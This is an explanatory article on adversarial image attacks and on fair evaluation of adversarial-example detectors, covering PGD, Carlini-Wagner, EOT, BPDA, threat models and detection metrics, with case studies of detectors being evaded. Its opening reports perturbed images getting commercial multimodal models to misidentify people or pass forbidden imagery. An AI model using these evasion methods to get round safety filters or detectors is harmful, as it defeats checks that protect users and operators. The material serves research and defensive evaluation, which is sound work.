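# Adaptive attacks on adversarial example detectors, and how to evaluate detectors fairly

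## What adversarial example detectors do and how attacks are computed

An adversarial example is an input, in most research an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers first described this weakness in neural networks around 2013, and it persists in current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered images with a standard attack and publicly available image models, then gave them to commercial systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get six such models to misidentify a person or let forbidden imagery through, and between 22% and 100% succeeded, depending on the case.

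An adversarial example detector works alongside a classifier and rejects inputs that appear to have been altered to fool it. Many published detectors catch the attacks their designers tried but fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular detector they target. Telling a sound detector from a badly tested one requires knowing some terminology and how attackers compute their images.

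### The classifier and the perturbation budget

A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. A final function, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label $f(x)$ is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label $t$. Papers that propose attacks often report targeted attacks because they are harder, since every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack.

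The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. The altered image $x'$ has to satisfy $\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$ under some measure of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual measures. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The $L_2$ distance is Euclidean distance over all pixel values, and $L_0$ counts how many pixels differ. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74. None of these measures matches human perception exactly, as the paper acknowledges, but a fixed budget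 makes experiments comparable.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector $g$ gives each input $x$ a score, and a higher score means the input is more suspicious. The operator picks a threshold $\varphi$, and the system rejects $x$ whenever $g(x) > \varphi$. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that it rejects.

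The operator can set the threshold without seeing any attacks. For each predicted class, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the detector's scores on clean images kept out of training. About 5% of clean images then score above the threshold, so the FPR is about 5%. The TPR at that threshold depends on the attack.

Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also rejects more clean ones. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUC or AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) interpret the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect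 detector gives 100%.

AUC lets evaluators avoid choosing a threshold, but much of the curve lies at false positive rates too high for practical use. AUC also doesn't account for how rare attacks may be. Suppose 100 images in 100,000 are adversarial and a detector works at 90% TPR and 5% FPR. It catches 90 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is a real attack. This is a good reason to report the TPR at a low, fixed FPR alongside the AUC, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far do at FPRs of 1% and 5%.

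### What detectors examine

Each detector is based on a guess about how adversarial inputs differ from clean ones. Detectors fall into four families, depending on where they look for that difference.

Some detectors examine the image's pixel statistics and don't use the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel use principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a mixture of patterns ordered by how much of the variation among training images each one explains. They observed that adversarial images put abnormal weight on the patterns that explain very little. Their detector scores an image by the variance of its coefficients on those last patterns, from the 2,500th onward for CIFAR-10.

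Other detectors need only the classifier's scores. The simplest flag inputs whose top probability is low, while more elaborate ones check whether the prediction is stable when the image is altered. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares the classifier's predictions on the image and on a simplified copy, either blurred or with fewer colour levels, and flags the input as adversarial if they differ greatly. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) instead adds random noise and measures how the gaps between logits change. The premise is that attacks overfit to the exact pixel values of one image, so noise partly undoes the attack and the logits move back toward the true class.

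**Internal layers.** Between the pixels and the logits, a network computes many intermediate values, its activations. A method that Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017, and that Roth and colleagues summarise, fits a density estimate to the activations of the last hidden layer and asks whether a new input falls in a sparsely populated region. (An attacker can aim at this layer too, with a feature adversary, an altered image whose activations copy those of a clean image from another class.)

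The last family of detectors trains a second network to learn the difference between clean and adversarial inputs from examples. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trains a classifier as usual, generates an adversarial version of every training image, and freezes the classifier's weights. It then trains a small branch, attached to one of the classifier's layers, to output the probability that an input is adversarial. Since the branch takes activations as input, the method overlaps with the internal-layer family. Vashagh and Razavi-Far copy the whole classifier and train the copy to recover the true labels of attacked images. Their detector's score is 1 minus the probability that the copy gives to the original classifier's answer.

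### Projected gradient descent

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label $y$. The attacker uses backpropagation, as in training, to compute the gradient $\nabla_x L(x,y)$, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. This requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network's design and weights.

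Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, repeats one update:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget it runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting image within distance $\epsilon$ of the original.
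2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip every value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and to the valid range of 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then start again from other random points and keep the best result.

Suppose an attack starts at the original image, where a pixel has the value 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient for that pixel stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step reaches 110, and clipping returns it to 108. For an $L_2$ budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shrinks the total change whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$. A targeted attack lowers the loss for label $t$ instead of raising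 the loss for $y$.

PGD at 8/255 cut the test accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 model, which Roth and colleagues used as a baseline, from 96.2% to 2.6%. To see how much better an attack could do, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images from MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different images but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. However, these experiments used only a classifier's loss, and the search may behave quite differently when the attack must also evade a detector.

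### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss inside it. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 fixes the outcome, a chosen label $t$, and looks for the smallest change that produces it. In its $L_2$ form it solves

$$\text{minimise } \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the logits are 9 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for truck, and the attacker wants truck, the difference is 9 − 2 = 7. Gradient descent changes the image to shrink this difference, and the label becomes truck when the difference drops below zero. With $\kappa = 0$ the loss stops falling at that point, and only the distance term still changes the image, moving it back toward the original. With $\kappa = 5$ the loss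 keeps falling until the truck logit is 5 above every other logit.

Raising $\kappa$ therefore produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger change to the image. The choice of $\kappa$ affects detection because an image that has barely crossed the boundary between two classes has an unusually low top probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that, for this reason, adversarial images are often easy to tell from clean ones when the attack stops at about 50% confidence.

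The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search moves far from the original image. Carlini and Wagner choose it by binary search, with 20 values of $c$ and up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each, which makes the attack much slower than PGD. To keep pixel values valid, they optimise a substitute variable $w$ and set $x' = \tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. They also round the final image to whole pixel levels before checking whether the attack succeeded, because rounding can erase perturbations this small.

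Using logits rather than probabilities in $\ell$ can determine whether the attack works. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, including the same margin written with probabilities and with logits. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target labels and the $\tanh$ substitution, the probability version succeeded on 44% of attempts and the logit version on all of them.

The reason is the shape of softmax. Along a straight line from a clean image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises roughly linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. For one probability-based loss, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial one. To move the image at all, $c$ must be about a million to offset the tiny initial gradient. Once the gradient has grown, a $c$ that large makes the distance term negligible, and the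 search no longer limits how much it changes the image. No single $c$ works at both ends of the path. The gradients of logits vary far less, so one constant can work throughout. An $L_\infty$ PGD attack mostly avoids this problem even with cross-entropy, since it has no $c$ and its sign step discards the size of the gradient.

### Random and non-differentiable steps

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both need useful gradients. A defence that adds random noise gives a different gradient on every run, and a defence that rounds pixel values gives no useful gradient. Attackers have a standard way to handle each problem.

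For randomness the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker optimises the average of the loss $L(x,y;r)$ over the random choices $r$ that the defence may make. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so $n$ random draws are enough to estimate it, and the method carries over to any randomised function, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*:

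$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L(x,y;r)\big] \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x,y;r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x L(x,y;r_n)}{n}$$

EOT began as a way to fool classifiers in the physical world, where the camera's viewpoint varies randomly. Its inventors optimised the surface pattern of a toy turtle over random poses, lighting conditions and printing errors, then 3D-printed it. In 100 photographs from varied angles, an image classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. An attacker can use the same averaging against a detector that adds noise to its input, such as the one by Roth and colleagues.

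For steps without a usable gradient, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence when computing the output, and swaps in a smooth stand-in for the awkward step only when computing the gradient. Many defences first clean the image with some function $h$ whose output stays close to its input, $h(x) \approx x$. The identity function is then a good enough stand-in, and the gradient at a point $\hat{x}$ becomes

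$$\nabla_x f(h(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=h(\hat{x})}$$

Reducing the number of colour levels, as feature squeezing does, is a step of this kind. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient is zero and PGD would leave the image unchanged. With BPDA, the attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies it to the unrounded one. Each update is slightly wrong, so the attack tends to need more of them. BPDA's substitute for the non-differentiable step should be used only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, their attacks became many times weaker or failed completely.

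### From correct classification to detection

Researchers first tried the obvious defence, a classifier that labels adversarial examples correctly, but made little progress. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defence had yet succeeded at this and that researchers had turned to detection for this reason. The best result that year came from Mądry and colleagues, who used adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial images made with PGD. Their network reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks, far below what ordinary networks score on clean images.

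An advantage of detection is that it can leave a working classifier unchanged. Xu and colleagues add that detecting an attack is useful even when the correct label is unknown. In their examples, an autonomous drone can return to base, and the operator of an online service can identify a malicious client from failed attempts before one succeeds.

Detection also looked easier than robust classification, because a detector may reject an altered image, whereas a robust classifier must label it correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) formally defines the task for a classifier with a reject option. The classifier must label the clean image $x$ correctly, and for every image within the budget it must either give the correct label or reject. The requirement on clean images rules out the trivial detector that rejects everything.

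For the attacker, that second answer means a second condition. A targeted attack on a detector and classifier together needs one image $x'$ with

$$f(x') = t, \qquad g(x') \le \varphi, \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$$

PGD handles the first and third conditions well, because misclassification can go into the loss and clipping enforces the budget. No comparable clipping operation exists for the detector. As Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, the condition on $g$ is as nonlinear as the condition on $f$, so at least one of the two remains a constraint that ordinary gradient descent cannot handle directly. Even if many images within $\epsilon$ fool the classifier and many pass the detector, the attack fails unless it finds one that does both.

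## Fixing the attacker's knowledge, the perturbation budget and the measure of success

Before running any attack, an evaluator has to decide what the attacker knows about the classifier $f$ and the detector $g$, how large the budget $\epsilon$ is, where the threshold $\varphi$ sits and what counts as a success. The threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because nobody can properly test the defence's claim without it. The budget has to be limited because an attacker who can change an image freely can defeat any detector by submitting a genuine photo of something else. The threat model also has to be fixed before the attack, or the defender could rule out each new attack afterwards.

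### Three attackers

In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner distinguished three attackers by what each one knows. They called the oblivious attacker "zero-knowledge" and the white-box attacker "perfect-knowledge".

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How to run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | The classifier, but not that a detector exists | Attack the classifier alone, then run the detector on the results |
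| Limited-knowledge | The type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data | Train a substitute on separate data, attack it, and try the images on the real system |
| White-box | The design and parameters of both classifier and detector | Attack both together |

Each attacker in the table can do everything that the one above it can do. If oblivious attacks get past a detector, better-informed attackers can use the same images, so the detector has failed all three tests. If no white-box attack works, attackers who know less will fail too. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running only when the oblivious attack fails and the white-box attack succeeds. It then measures how much protection comes from keeping the detector's parameters secret. Secrecy gave little protection to most of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested this way.

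Two of their ten cases show how this works. The detector from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images made with two weak attacks. It failed at the oblivious stage, when the Carlini-Wagner attack targeted the classifier alone. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the adversarial images but also flagged 28% of clean ones. Another defence retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, and on MNIST it caught 98.5% of oblivious attacks. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

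A detector passes the white-box test only if no white-box attack works, which is a much stronger claim than saying the evaluator's own attack failed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and look only at the loss, and so can also use every black-box attack. If an attack that uses no gradients beats the evaluator's white-box attack, the white-box attack needs more work.

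### Why white-box is the default

The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and that only a small secret, such as a key, should need protecting. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and if attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input qualifies, but a single random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Athalye and colleagues say that even in weaker threat models, the attacker should at least know the network's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it.

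A white-box attacker is also useful to researchers who aren't defending against a particular adversary. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker's deliberate search for failures is a better measure of the worst case.

They see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker as a threat model in its own right. Anyone who publishes a detector must expect attackers to read about it, so catching oblivious attacks is a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner included this attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against it. They later regretted not saying so and asked researchers to stop citing their paper to justify it. An oblivious test is still a quick sanity check, since a detector that fails it needs no further testing.

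The meaning of "adaptive" also needs checking. In a dispute over a defence called Sabre, its developers used "adaptive attack" to mean running a set of fixed attacks and reporting the worst result. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* rejects this and keeps the standard meaning, an attack designed around the details of the defence. Tests that meet the standard meaning may still be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet they reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined to substantially below what had been claimed.

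White-box testing is still standard in recent work on detectors. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical detector and assumes an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the detector, under an $L_\infty$ budget. Vashagh and Razavi-Far write that a credible evaluation requires attacking the detector directly, checking that the altered images stay within the budget and reporting how often the attack succeeds.

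### The case for weaker attackers

Many deployed systems don't give attackers this much access. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that threat models should take the attacker's costs into account. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and usually can't query it. Small arbitrary changes are also hard to make because the features of network traffic constrain one another.

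Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that third parties could access both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that third parties could access the inputs, with or without access to the model. Some 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries and 15.5% allowed unlimited queries. Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries.

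This is good evidence that white-box results overstate the immediate danger to many systems. It's weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the survey asked what access companies grant, and attackers may obtain more. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) also said they fine-tune third-party models, so an attacker may be able to obtain a model closely related to the secret one. A defender can reasonably claim security against, say, an attacker with 100 queries and no access to the parameters. But the claim should state those limits, and the test should still use an attacker who knows how the detector works.

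### The budget, the dataset and the target

An attack meant to refute a defence's claim must stay within the perturbation budget that the defence claims to withstand. If a defender claims to withstand $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues say, an attack paper has to stay below 1.5. An attack that succeeds with an $L_\infty$ change of 0.1 would be useful to know about but wouldn't refute the claim, since such a change to a CIFAR-10 image can have an $L_2$ length of about 5.5. Bryniarski and colleagues tested each detector under its original threat model and also at standard budgets, so that readers can compare detectors.

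Some budgets are too large to make sense. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Tramèr found a subtler case, an MNIST detector that reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks with $L_2$ changes of up to 8.9. The average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit is much smaller than 8.9. An attacker could therefore replace an image with a genuine image of a different digit, which no detector could recognise as an attack, so the reported test must have been far too weak.

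The threat model should limit what the attacker may change, but not how the attacker searches. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. The activation-density detector of Feinman and colleagues caught oblivious attacks on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of the adversarial images as more typical than the originals. They therefore recommend testing on several datasets, not just MNIST. When Bryniarski and colleagues attacked detectors, they tested each one on the dataset where it performed best, so that nobody could blame the dataset for its failure.

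An attacker makes a stronger case against a defence with targeted attacks, while a defender should report untargeted ones, because a system that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one. In practice, one untargeted run may miss an adversarial image that targeted runs would find, since it usually lowers the model's score for the correct class, while a targeted run raises the score for a particular wrong class. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying both and stating which produced each result. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this means up to nine targeted runs per image. Sometimes only one kind of error matters, as in malware detection, where the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless.

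### Counting a success

Let $h$ be the classifier and detector combined. It outputs the label $f(x)$ if $g(x) \le \varphi$, and otherwise the symbol $\bot$, meaning "rejected". Robust risk with detection is the share of images on which this system can break Tramèr's requirement, that it label the clean image correctly and never give an altered version a wrong label:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{h(x)\ne y \ \text{ or } \ h(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

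The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Rejecting a clean image counts as a failure. In a hypothetical test with 100 images, the classifier mislabels 5 clean images and the detector wrongly rejects 4 others. For 30 of the remaining 91, an attacker finds an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. The measured risk is 39%, and the robust accuracy with detection is 61%.

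The maximum covers every image within the budget, but an experiment tries only some of them, so a better attack can raise the measured risk but never lower it. For papers that don't report the risk, Tramèr computes an upper bound by adding the FPR, the share of attacks missed and the error rate on clean images. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the reported figures were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its risk would be at most 44%. The bound may count some images twice, and it holds only if the 19% is the miss rate for the strongest possible attack. Tramèr also uses robust risk with detection in a theorem that compares detectors with robust classifiers, which helps to judge whether a claim is plausible.

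Bryniarski and colleagues measure attack success with SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that produce the chosen label and go undetected when the detector's threshold is set to reject N% of clean images. An SR@5 of 94% can mean that 94 attacks in 100 fool the classifier and the detector catches none of them, or that all 100 fool the classifier and the detector catches 6. In both cases 94 attacks succeed, but reporting the classifier's and detector's results separately would show how much the detector contributes.

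Both N and the budget affect the result. Bryniarski and colleagues tested one of their attacks on a detector called Dense Layer Analysis. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01, SR@5 was 83% and SR@50 was 44%. At a budget of 0.031, close to 8/255, the figures were 100% and 87%. The researchers chose N = 5 because many earlier papers use it, and N = 50 as an extreme upper limit, since a detector that rejects half of all clean images is of little use.

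### False alarms

The rarer attacks are, the smaller the share of a detector's alarms that are real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector from the earlier example (90% TPR, 5% FPR) receives a million inputs, of which ten are adversarial. It catches nine and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 5,000 is real, compared with about one in 56 when one input in 1,000 was adversarial. Lowering the FPR to 1% still leaves about 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at the same TPR, the FPR would have to be about nine in a million.

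The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector without considering how rare attacks are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists it among the common pitfalls of the field, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection. According to Erbacher, most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raise false alarms on about one harmless event in 100, while the best, which are rare, do so on about one in 1,000.

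*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* describes a pitfall in which readers overestimate a detector even when its reported rates are correct.

Balanced test sets encourage this mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) proposes a detector for models that process both images and text. It sets the threshold for an FPR of 2%, then reports precision, the share of alarms that are real, on a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. If a detector with that FPR caught 90% of attacks, its precision would be about 98% on such a set but below 0.05% on a million inputs containing ten attacks.

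The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Asking a user to retake a photo is a minor inconvenience, while stopping a vehicle may be dangerous. Carlini and colleagues add that if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm, any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable.

### What to report for a detector

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a detector, since, as Carlini and Wagner point out, one with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless. On a balanced test set, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and never raises a false alarm is 60% accurate, and so is one that catches every attack but rejects 80% of clean images.

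AUC has a similar problem, because two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at a low FPR. One detector might catch 80% of attacks with no false alarms, with its ROC curve then rising in a straight line to 100% at an FPR of 100%. Another's TPR might climb in a straight line from zero to 100% as the FPR goes from zero to 20%. Both have an AUC of 0.9, but at an FPR of 1% the first catches about 80% of attacks and the second 5%. Tramèr had to leave out papers that gave only an AUC, because it gives no useful bound on the robust risk.

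For these reasons, Carlini and Wagner ask evaluators to report both the FPR and the TPR, and at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%, so that readers can compare detectors at the same point. They prefer a full ROC curve. By the false-alarm arithmetic, even 1% may be far too high for a system that is rarely attacked, so an evaluator should also report the TPR at the FPR the system would use in practice.

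Carlini and colleagues add several rules for defences that reject inputs:

- Report accuracy on clean data, with a curve that shows how it falls as the threshold becomes stricter.
- Check ordinary noisy images too. Rejecting an adversarial image may be acceptable where rejecting a slightly grainy photo is not.
- Give the attack access to the whole defence, including the detector.
- Count success image by image, across all attacks, instead of reporting only an average for each attack.

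The last rule can change a result greatly. Suppose three attacks each beat the system on 30 of 100 images, and no image falls to more than one of them. A table of averages would show a 30% success rate for each attack, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 90 images. For a detector, the evaluator must keep the threshold fixed across the three attacks, because a defender can't choose a new one for each attack.

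## Finding the signature a detector relies on and testing whether an attacker can remove it

Every detector computes some quantity, its signature, that its designers expect to differ between clean and adversarial images. After settling the threat model, the evaluator should identify the signature and work out why adversarial images have unusual values of it. An adversarial example only has to lie within the perturbation budget and be misclassified. If the unusual values follow from those two conditions, every attack will produce them. But an attacker can avoid them if they come from the loss that one attack optimises, the point where that attack stops, or a quirk of the dataset.

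*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that adversarial images must differ statistically from the training images. A classifier learns an approximation of how the training images in each class are distributed, so it would label adversarial images correctly if they followed the same distribution. Since it mislabels them, they must follow a different one. A consistent statistical test, which detects any difference between distributions given enough samples, will therefore tell the two apart.

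The argument helps a defender less than it seems to. The "enough samples" it requires may be far more than anyone can collect. The only difference it guarantees is that the classifier mislabels adversarial images, and a defender can't check that without already knowing the correct labels. After defeating ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from clean ones.

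An evaluator can test a proposed signature in four steps:

1. Compare the detector's scores on clean images with its scores on images from several attacks that have different objectives.
2. Repeat the comparison on a second dataset.
3. Find the pixels, components or outputs that produce the difference.
4. Build an attack that keeps the quantity at a value typical of clean images, and measure how much more the image has to change.

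### Pixel statistics

On MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which is based on principal component analysis (PCA), measures the variance of the 700th to 784th coefficients. It had an AUC of 100% against both a single-step and an iterative attack. Every adversarial digit from the single-step attack scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average. A gap that large is a good reason to find out what causes it.

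Carlini and Wagner found a signature in the border pixels of MNIST images. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the edge pixels are nearly always zero. PCA puts such pixels in the last components, and the last 74 of the 784 explain less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. The detector divides each coefficient by the square root of its component's variance. For a variance of $10^{-30}$, this multiplies the coefficient by $10^{15}$, so even a faint grey pixel at the edge produces a very large score. Ordinary attacks change the edge pixels along with all the others.

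The signature on MNIST came from the dataset's blank border, which CIFAR-10 photographs lack. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and those from their own attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported AUCs of 92.8% and 100% there, but they used a simple iterative attack and a single step of 10/255, so the signature they found came from their choice of attack.

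Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their own detector by adding barrier terms to the attack's loss that grow without limit as the variance approaches one standard deviation from the clean average. With these terms, the attack found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. They took this as a sign that evasion is difficult.

A simpler attack worked. Carlini and Wagner let the attacker change only the first $k$ components:

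$$x' = x + U_k a$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ principal directions, and the attacker optimises the coefficients $a$. If $k$ is below 700, the coefficients that the MNIST detector uses are the same in $x'$ as in $x$. The detector therefore gives both images the same score, apart from small effects of clipping pixels to the valid range, so the attacker's objective doesn't need a term for evading the detector.

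This attack would be impractical if adversarial images depended heavily on the later components. A defence by Bhagoji and colleagues can be used to test this, because it trains the classifier on only the first $K$ components, so changes to the others have no effect. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such models on MNIST, with $K$ from 9 to 784. The hardest to attack kept 25 components and required changes nearly three times as large as the model that kept all 784.

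Despite that apparent gain, even the best of the 26 models was easier to attack than almost any standard convolutional network with no defence. An undefended convolutional network was also more accurate (99.5%). The 26 models were small fully connected networks, because PCA destroys the spatial layout that convolutional networks use. To separate the effect of PCA from that of the architecture, Carlini and Wagner projected each image onto its first principal components, converted it back into an image and trained a convolutional network on the result. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original images, so restricting an attacker to the main components does little to hinder the attack.

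Blurring failed in a similar way. Li and Li had proposed replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood before classification. This undid 80% of the low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, and an attacker who didn't plan for the blur needed changes three times as large to overcome it. But the blur is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so Carlini and Wagner treated it as an extra first layer and attacked $F(\mathrm{blur}(x))$ directly. They needed no larger changes than for the undefended network.

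Later detectors use finer pixel statistics from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. An evaluator can still ask which signature such a detector relies on and whether an attacker can remove it.

### Batches of images and hidden layers

A detector might do better by examining many images at once. Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are:

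$$\mathrm{MMD}(X_1,X_2)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_{1i})-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f(x_{2i})\right)$$

The formula uses the function in a family $\mathcal F$ whose average differs most between the two sets. If the two sets come from the same distribution, that difference is small.

To judge whether a discrepancy is large, the defender first computes it between a trusted set and a suspect batch. The defender then shuffles all the inputs together, splits them at random and computes it again, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a discrepancy at least as large as the original. A p-value below 0.05 suggests that the suspect batch comes from a different distribution. Grosse and colleagues reported that 50 adversarial inputs were often sufficient to detect the difference on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data.

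Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, which they had not adapted to evade it. On MNIST the test failed to distinguish 100 adversarial images from clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000, the entire test set. Grosse and colleagues later added a note to their paper acknowledging that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, though these attacks require more computation.

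The setting already favored the defender because every image in the suspect batch was adversarial. A few altered images sent among many ordinary ones are harder for the test to detect, and a positive result doesn't identify which images are altered. Work on such tests has continued, from *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) to *USAD*, so the 2017 failure applies to only one version of the test.

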